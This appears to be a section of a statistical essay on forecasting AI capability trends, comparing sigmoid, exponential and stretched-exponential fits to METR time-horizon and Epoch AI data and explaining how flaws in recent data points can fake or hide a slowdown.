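When the preprint appeared, a result from a newer model was already available to test the sigmoid. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, five days after the last of the 15 models, and METR added it to its chart on 19 December. Its horizon on the original tasks was 289 minutes, well above the sigmoid's ceiling of about 210. The interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so this result alone could not rule out the ceiling. But when Opus 4.5 is added to the raw-scale fit, the best sigmoid fits practically no better than an exponential. The evidence for a ceiling therefore depends on leaving out one model, which makes it an unreliable warning of a slowdown.

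METR also changed its task set in January 2026, which complicates later comparisons. The new set has 228 tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. The change raised the horizon estimates for Opus 4.5 by 11% and GPT-5 by 55%, and lowered those for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. A newer model's estimated horizon might therefore be up to about 1.5 times what the old tasks would have given.

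Later results exceeded the sigmoid's 3.5-hour ceiling by a wider margin. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* (Gulyas, 2026) used a different fitting method and estimated 6.2 hours for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. METR (2026) estimated 11 hours and 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Even the lower end of that interval is above the ceiling. Excluding the public tasks reduced METR's estimate to 7 hours and 11 minutes, still twice the ceiling.

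By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. On 20 November 2026, it published results from a new set of much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The one-week figure is rough because most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates, but it is about eleven times the sigmoid's ceiling.

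The table compares these results with the two curves fitted to the 15 models, the sigmoid fitted in minutes and the exponential fitted on logarithms. All values in the table are in hours.

| Model | Sigmoid | Exponential | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 12 |
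| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 3.5 | 6.1 | About 40 |

The exponential, with its seven-month doubling, also failed as a forecast for 2026. Until early 2026 it was slightly further off than the sigmoid, because it gave so much weight to the slower growth of earlier years. By September it was too low by a factor of more than six. An exponential based only on models since 2024 would have done much better. Extending the 109-day doubling from o1's 39-minute horizon in December 2024 gives a horizon of about 10 hours for Opus 4.6.

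The sigmoid's inflection point was also wrong, because absolute growth did not peak in June 2025. Frontier horizons grew by less than three hours in the nearly seven years up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and by more than thirty hours in the ten months after it.

The two-component model allowed more growth, but its plateau would probably still be far below a work week. When reasoning reaches its inflection point, r is at half its maximum, so if base capability has nearly levelled off by then, the horizon can at most double afterwards. Ge and colleagues projected that their model would stay close to METR's exponential until early July 2026. That exponential was at a little over four hours in June, so the plateau would be roughly nine hours or less.

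These results do not rule out a plateau at some higher level, because a logistic with a ceiling of a thousand hours would look almost exponential at forty hours. They also do not show that reasoning can keep improving at this pace, or that developers will find a successor when it stops. Ge and colleagues wrote that only knowledge of the field could settle whether another breakthrough was coming, and that judgement has held up better than their curve. Their warning about fragile forecasts has also held up, although the forecasts turned out to be too low.

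*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a critique from May 2026, ranks the paper first in a list of misidentified sigmoids because the next model released was above the paper's curve. The list also includes a series of solar power forecasts that repeatedly predicted growth would level off, though it continued each year. The post argues that a forecaster who knows nothing about what drives a trend should expect it to last about as long again as it already has. Under the usual form of this rule, a trend that has lasted T years has a t/(T + t) chance of ending within the next t years. Counting from 2019, AI progress had lasted seven years, so the chance of its ending within two more was 2/9, or 22%.

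That number depends on the starting date, much as β depends on time zero. METR's trend became steeper in 2024. Measured from then, the trend had lasted only about two years, and the chance of a change within two more is about 50%. The rule also doesn't predict whether the change will be a slowdown or another acceleration.

### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

In April 2026, two months after the preprint, Epoch AI published a better-designed comparison. It tested each curve on data left out of its fit, across four measures of capability. Two were the logarithm of METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Epoch AI built the other two from mathematics benchmarks and from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

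The eight curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola. Epoch AI had decided in advance to rank them mainly by their average error over the six months after each expanding window of data. For METR's time horizons, the first window ended in January 2024.

Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fit those three best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Epoch AI and Ge and colleagues therefore agree that reasoning changed the trend, but Ge and colleagues expected a temporary boost, while Epoch AI measured a faster trend that had not yet slowed.

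Epoch AI could not determine the exact shape of the acceleration. To test how secure each ranking was, it repeated the comparison after removing single observations or short blocks of data, and kept every curve that beat the overall winner in at least five percent of these trials. Several accelerating curves met this threshold on each of the three measures. The main conclusions also held when Epoch AI prepared the data differently, for example by using all the main numbered releases instead of only the record-setters. Using only record-setters can make progress look faster just because companies release models more often.

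The study was not designed to find a slowdown. Epoch AI required the power law's exponent to be above 1 and the quadratic, exponential and logarithmic curves to bend upwards or not at all. The hyperbola always bends upwards. If growth had been gradually slowing, the curves with adjustable bends would have flattened into straight lines, and the linear fit would probably have been chosen because it is simpler.

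This matters for the fourth measure, WeirdML, where a straight line fitted best. Epoch AI correctly concluded that progress there had not accelerated, but the result does not exclude a gradual slowdown. Two of the eight curves could have shown a sudden slowdown, because the pair of lines could have had a lower slope for reasoning models and another curve allowed one break in either direction. Neither fitted best on WeirdML, although Epoch AI warns that it had only about a year of data there from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably.

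The restriction matters less for the other three measures, because their series bend upwards and a curve that bends downwards would have been unlikely to fit them best. Even so, allowing negative bends and adding a logistic would have taken little extra work and would have made the study a test for slowdowns as well.

### A fit that could bend either way

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical analysis on the forum LessWrong, does allow both directions. It jointly estimates the difficulty of METR's tasks and the ability of each model, and tries four shapes for how ability grows: linear, quadratic, a power law and an S-curve with a ceiling. Difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, so linear growth in ability means an exponential time horizon, and power-law growth means a stretched exponential with the power as β.

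This analysis is the closest thing to a test of the stretched exponential on AI data, although it does not use that name. The estimated power was above 1, so METR's data up to GPT-5.2 favoured acceleration over a gradual slowdown without a ceiling. But the S-curve fitted about as well as the other three shapes, so the data could not rule out a ceiling just ahead.

The curves' forecasts differed far more than their fits to the data. On average, the straight line reached a horizon of one working month (about 167 hours) in September 2028, the power law in January 2028 and the quadratic in November 2027. The S-curve almost never reached it. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is 40 hours and the 3.6-month doubling continues, models will reach one working month in spring 2027. That is near the early end of the ranges for the two accelerating curves and almost a year before the straight line's range begins.

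### Whether capabilities on other work are slowing

A computer can check the answers to METR's tasks and to the mathematics and programming problems behind Epoch AI's three accelerating measures. Developers can train models most easily on such tasks, because reinforcement learning needs a reliable way to reward success. Capabilities could be growing more slowly on work that is harder to score, and a curve fitted to METR's series would not show this.

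METR's November update includes a few tasks of this kind. In one, models had to design evaluations that METR could use in its own research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal adds that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came out "borderline above the bar" on the design task, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. That is progress, but the tasks are too few and the grades too coarse to fit a growth curve.

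Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a stronger claim using data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, he finds horizons on real work of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates derived from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than those estimates imply.

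Two series can stay 40-fold apart while growing at the same rate, so the difference in level does not show a slowdown. The difference in growth would be evidence of slower progress on real work, but it covers only four months, barely more than one doubling time on METR's trend. In that time, a change in the mix of tasks that employees give to the models could hide a real doubling or create the appearance of one.

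## How flaws in the data distort each fit

The newest points in a growth series most affect whether a fitted curve bends, and they are usually the least reliable. Companies keep some of their latest models secret, analysts are still correcting early estimates, and tests contain few tasks hard enough for the strongest systems. An error shared by only two or three of these points can create an apparent slowdown or hide a real one.

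### What two understated points do

Suppose a quantity grows exactly fivefold a year for ten years and is recorded at the end of each year, but the last two recorded values are half the true values. Each year of growth adds log₁₀ 5 = 0.699 orders of magnitude (OOM), and each error lowers its recorded value by log₁₀ 2 = 0.301 OOM.

To find the change in the exponential's slope, multiply each error by its distance from the middle of the record, add the results, and divide by the sum of all the squared distances. The middle is year 5.5, so the last two points are 3.5 and 4.5 years away, and the squared distances for all ten points add up to 82.5:

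change in slope = −0.301 · (3.5 + 4.5) / 82.5 = −0.029 OOM per year.

The slope falls from 0.699 to 0.670, which lowers estimated growth from 5-fold to 4.7-fold a year.

Adding a squared term to the line measures the apparent curvature. For ten evenly spaced points, the least-squares weights for a bend are 6, 2, −1, −3, −4, −4, −3, −1, 2 and 6, and their squares add up to 132. The yearly change in the fitted growth rate is therefore

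−0.301 · (2 + 6) / 132 = −0.018 OOM per year.

Fitted growth falls from 5.6-fold to 3.9-fold a year over the nine years between the first and last points, although true growth never changed. The weights also show that an error in the middle has the opposite effect, so understated values there bend the curve upwards.

The next table shows all three curves fitted to the logarithms of the same ten values. Time zero for the stretched exponential is the start of the first year.

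| Curve | Bend | Growth per year at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | None | 4.7× |
| Stretched exponential | β about 0.89 | 4.2× |
| Logistic | Ceiling about 1.9 times the last recorded value | 2.3× |

The true last value is twice the recorded one, so the true series has already passed the fitted logistic's ceiling. The logistic and the stretched exponential each reduce the squared errors by nearly half compared with the exponential. With ten points, AIC and BIC require only about a 20% reduction to justify one extra parameter, so both criteria would favour a curve that shows a slowdown that did not happen.

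Random scatter partly masks a systematic error, so the error causes more false alarms in a precise series than in a noisy one. If values scatter by a factor of two, a test designed to have a 5% false-alarm rate would raise a false alarm about 15% of the time. With scatter of about 25%, it would do so almost 60% of the time.

### Which way each flaw pushes

The next table assumes that true growth is steady. "None" means that the logistic fit has no finite ceiling, so it could miss a real slowdown.

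| Flaw | Exponential slope | β | Logistic ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest recent models missing | Too low | Too low | Too low |
| Recent compute estimates too high | Too high | Too high | None |
| Record-setters only, while releases become more frequent | Too high | Too high | None |
| Several steadily growing companies merged | Between the companies' rates | Too high | None |
| New kind of training left out | Too low | Too low | Too low |
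| New kind of training included during its surge | Too high | Too high | None |
| Test score with a maximum | Too low | Too low | Set by the test |
| Time horizon estimated near or beyond the longest tasks | Too high | Too high | None |

### Missing models and revised estimates

Models missing from the data at random make a fit less precise but do not bias it. However, companies tend to withhold their newest and strongest models. For example, Anthropic's charts of December 2026 included three unreleased models, from August, September and November (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model.

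A constant delay between training and release shifts the series of public models later without changing its slope, but if the delay lengthens, the newest public models fall below the trend. In a series growing fivefold a year, six extra months of delay lower the latest value by a factor of 2.2, slightly more than the error in the worked example. A company's progress could therefore appear to slow because the company has become more cautious about releasing models.

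Compute estimates can also be too high. 机器之心 also reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said people often overestimate the company's training compute. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many used far less. If a database had listed one of them at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, correcting the entry would lower that point by more than a factor of three.

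Lowering an overestimate for a recent model can reveal a real slowdown that the old estimate had hidden. It can also create a false one if the same method overestimated earlier models and nobody corrects those estimates. Analysts should therefore apply a new estimation method to the whole series, or at least mark which points they have revised.

### Record-setting models and merged companies

A series of record-setting models depends on how many models companies release, because the best of many is usually further above average than the best of a few. Suppose comparable models scatter around the trend by 0.3 OOM. Ignoring growth within the year, the best of three is on average 0.25 OOM above the trend, and the best of thirty is 0.61 OOM above it. If yearly releases rose from three to thirty, the record would gain an extra factor of 2.3 without a change in the underlying trend. A later fall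 in releases would reverse this gain and look like a slowdown.

Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves partly accounted for release frequency by using two daily series. For one, Epoch carried the best score forward until a new record, and for the other, it drew a straight line between records. In the second series, a burst of releases doesn't count as faster progress merely because it adds more points.

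Merging companies into one frontier can make growth appear to accelerate when no company's growth has. Take two invented companies with revenues of 10 and 1, growing threefold and tenfold a year. Their combined revenue grows 3.6-fold in the first year, 4.8-fold in the second and 6.7-fold in the third. On a logarithmic scale, neither the sum of steady exponentials nor the highest of them at each moment can bend downwards. But if the faster company, having overtaken the other, slows to threefold growth after the third year, the total's growth drops from 6.7-fold to threefold. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd attributes the apparent acceleration in real revenue to Anthropic, whose growth might slow to the field's rate now that it had caught up with OpenAI.

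The same problem affects the 2024 acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index. In a November 2026 post in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous LessWrong contributor nostalgebraist argued that it was really OpenAI's acceleration. OpenAI's reasoning models overtook the others, so for a while the industry's frontier nearly matched OpenAI's trend. Anthropic's models showed no such break in 2024, but their pace roughly doubled in late 2025, which put Anthropic at the frontier. On this account, each company sped up once, by about a factor of two, and the frontier did not speed up twice.

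The scores that Epoch AI published with an earlier analysis of the index support the first part. OpenAI's best score rose by about 4 points a year from GPT-3.5 to the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It then jumped by more than 7 points in five weeks with o1-mini, and rose by 12 to 13 points a year from there to GPT-5.2. Anthropic's best score rose by about 11 points a year from Claude 2 to the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and by 14 points a year from there to Opus 4.5. The 11-point figure is rough, because the 90% interval for Claude 2 spans almost 20 points.

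nostalgebraist was answering METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, probably because of AI's help with research. nostalgebraist asks why the cause could not be the speedup from large-scale reinforcement learning, reaching Anthropic a year after OpenAI.

Newer scores complicate that explanation. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GPT-6 Astra 169 points and Claude Fable 5.2 174. Anthropic's best score therefore rose by about 25 points a year after Opus 4.5, but OpenAI's also sped up, to roughly 22 a year after GPT-5.2. Reasoning arriving late at Anthropic would not explain a second acceleration at OpenAI. The evidence for that acceleration is still thin, because if GPT-5.2's true score was at the top of its 90% interval, OpenAI's later pace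 was about 16 points a year, not far from its old trend.

The size of Anthropic's break also depends on which models are included and whether the fit allows a jump. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) contains versions of METR's graph with only public models, with only Opus models, and without trend lines. One reading is that Anthropic's much larger Mythos model caused a jump and that progress then continued at 1.63 times the old slope. If a forecast treats a one-time jump from an unusually large model as a permanently steeper slope, it will be too high, and later models that return to the trend will look like a slowdown. Outsiders cannot settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

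### Changes in what a series counts

Developers used to use nearly all their training compute for pretraining. They now also use a lot for reinforcement learning and for inference, which is the compute a model uses while answering. A series that leaves these out will flatten if developers move compute to them. Pretraining loss leaves them out too. A change in how developers measure a quantity can have a similar effect, as with the tokenizer OpenAI used for its loss record.

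Including reinforcement learning in the compute series can make growth appear to speed up and then slow down. Suppose pretraining compute grows fourfold a year, while reinforcement learning compute starts at one percent of that and grows tenfold a year. Total growth rises from 4.1-fold in the first year to 5.7-fold in the fifth, when the two are almost equal. If reinforcement learning growth then slows to fourfold, total growth does too. A stretched exponential fitted before that point would have a β above 1, and the return to fourfold growth would look like a slowdown even though pretraining growth had been steady.

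Something like this was foreseeable. In early 2025, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers said they could keep scaling reinforcement learning at that pace for only one or two years before reaching the limits of their computing infrastructure. A forecaster should plot the components as well as the total, because a fall in the total's growth rate does not show which part slowed. The total is still the right series for predicting chip demand.

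Capability scores make the components of AI progress harder to separate. Epoch AI notes that developers expanded reinforcement learning, inference and step-by-step reasoning within the same few months. WeirdML, the one measure that showed no acceleration, gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions, which may be why progress on WeirdML did not speed up. The curves for two test series can have different shapes because the tests give models different resources.

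### Tests that run out of hard tasks

Scores on a fixed test flatten when few unsolved questions remain. If the chance of a correct answer is a logistic function of ability, a gain of two units from the midpoint raises the score from 50% to 88%, and the next two units raise it only to 98%. A logistic curve fitted to the scores over time will have a ceiling of about 100% however fast ability grows. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, which is why its capabilities index combines many of them.

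METR's time horizon has no built-in maximum, and a shortage of hard tasks tends to inflate it. For a strong model, the fitted success curve crosses 50% near the length of the longest tasks in the set, where few tasks constrain it. If the curve falls too slowly as tasks get longer, it crosses 50% at too long a task length.

In March 2026, METR reported a mistake of this kind. Its fitting procedure had penalised steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less, which by itself bends the series downwards compared with its previous version. METR's fast trend, which doubles every 109 days, grows about 10.2-fold a year. If one model's horizon falls by 20% and that of a model from a year earlier stays the same, measured growth between them falls to 8.2-fold and the doubling time lengthens to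 121 days.

The note describes other choices that mostly affect the newest models. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very short tasks, which also flattened its curve. When METR replaced the model's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the new scores were strictly better. Fitting other reasonable curves changed the model's estimate by a factor of about 1.5.

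Errors in the task lengths add to the bias. METR found that 80% of its staff's length estimates were within a factor of four of the true value. The tasks that appear longest are likely to be shorter than they appear, just as the highest score in a noisy exam usually includes some luck. A rough correction for these errors lowered Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes, or to 5 hours 20 minutes using only private tasks, but had little effect on models before Opus 4.5. The lower figure moves Opus 4.6 back about four months on the 109-day trend. METR considers these corrections very uncertain and thinks the choice of tasks matters more than any of them.

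### Plotting the growth rate itself

Derivative-based analysis plots the growth rate instead of the quantity. On suitable axes, each of the three curves then becomes a straight line. An exponential gives a horizontal line. A stretched exponential gives the line of slope β − 1 described earlier when the growth rate and the age are both on logarithmic scales. A logistic gives a line that falls to zero at the ceiling when the growth rate is plotted against y. Systematic departures from the line show where a curve stops describing the data.

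A crossover is easier to see on a plot of the growth rate, because a change of slope in the original series becomes a step. If growth drops from fivefold to 2.5-fold per year at the end of year ten, then two years later the original series is 0.60 OOM below its old trend, on a chart that covers almost eight OOM. The growth rate, in OOM per year, drops by 43% at the break.

Rzoska and Drozd-Rzoska call their version "distortions-sensitive" and apply it to 12,000 years of world population. Their plot shows that the growth rate rose more than 40-fold between the fall of the Roman Empire and its peak near 1970, whereas on an ordinary logarithmic chart the modern era looks like a second exponential that replaced an older one around 1860. The plot also shows shorter disturbances, including dips from about 1914 to 1922 and from 1930 to 1948, and the years over which a single β applies.

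The exact date of the crossover is less certain than its existence. *Models of the World human population growth* (Golosovsky, 2009) puts the peak in 1962.

The method works well for population because the records are smooth compared with AI data. If each value scatters independently with a standard deviation of 0.3 OOM, the difference between two yearly values has a standard deviation of √2 · 0.3, or 0.42 OOM. That is larger than the 0.30 OOM drop from fivefold to 2.5-fold growth, so a single yearly growth rate can't reliably reveal the break. Halving the interval doubles the noise in the estimated rate, and lengthening it makes the break harder to date.

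The logarithm of the growth rate is also undefined when measured growth is zero or negative. With this scatter, that would happen in about one year in twenty at fivefold growth and one in six at 2.5-fold growth. Leaving those years out removes more low values after the slowdown than before it, which makes the slowdown look smaller. With noisy data, it is better to plot the growth rate on an ordinary scale.

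If shocks are permanent, as in Farmer and Lafond's random walk, differencing is the right approach, because yearly growth rates are then independent of each other.

A simple plot of annual growth would have exposed the error in the worked example. Recorded growth is fivefold every year except between years eight and nine, when it is 2.5-fold. The fitted curves show a continuing slowdown, but the data contain only one downward step. If the final value alone had been too low, the plot would have ended on the dip, and the forecaster would have had to wait for another point to see whether growth recovered.

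### Checks before raising an alarm

Removing the final two values from the worked example restores fivefold growth and eliminates the ceiling. A real slowdown that began long enough ago should still appear without the last one or two points, although the signal will be weaker. If the signal disappears, the slowdown may still be real, but the evidence for it rests on the least reliable data. Dropping recent points delays detection, as do rules that require a minimum number of points after a break. In its 2024 analysis of training compute, Epoch AI excluded any break that left fewer than ten models on one side. With six or seven frontier models a year, that rule prevents detection until about a year and a half after a slowdown starts.

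The choice of starting year can change the shape of the curve. Three extra quarters were enough to remove the bend from Nvidia's chip sales. Rzoska found no clear pattern when she plotted the most recent 25 years of world output on a logarithmic scale, but she obtained a power law after subtracting the 1989 level and counting time from that year. Forecasters should report the range of β and of the ceiling over all defensible starting years and, for the stretched exponential, over several choices of time zero.

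Refitting the curves to older versions of the dataset can show how much revisions affect the results. Each saved version's value for its latest year can also be compared with the current value for the same year. If later versions usually raise those values by 50%, the newest points today are probably too low by a similar amount. Changes in method can also affect the fit. Epoch AI first estimated that growth in its capabilities index sped up by 90% in April 2024. Its later version starts the faster trend in September 2024, at 14 points a year compared with 6 for non-reasoning models, an increase of about 130%. Yet the scores of four record-setting models that appear in both versions differ by at most 0.6 points. The break moved mainly because Epoch AI divided the data by type of model instead of by date.

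Fitting only the data added since the last version is an independent test, but usually a weak one. When Epoch AI did this in 2024 with just over two years of new models, it estimated that compute grew 4.4-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 11.8. That interval is consistent with an unchanged trend, a severe slowdown or a large acceleration.

*Separate fits for each company.* In the same analysis, compute for the largest models grew about fivefold a year at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and sevenfold at Meta, so the steady overall trend did not come from one company replacing another. Smaller samples can also produce false alarms. For Google DeepMind, a model with a slowdown in 2018 scored better on BIC than a plain exponential in every resampled dataset, but it did not better predict data left out of the fit, and Epoch AI kept the exponential. A slowdown that appears at several companies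 at about the same time, in data each reports separately, is much harder to explain as an error in the record.
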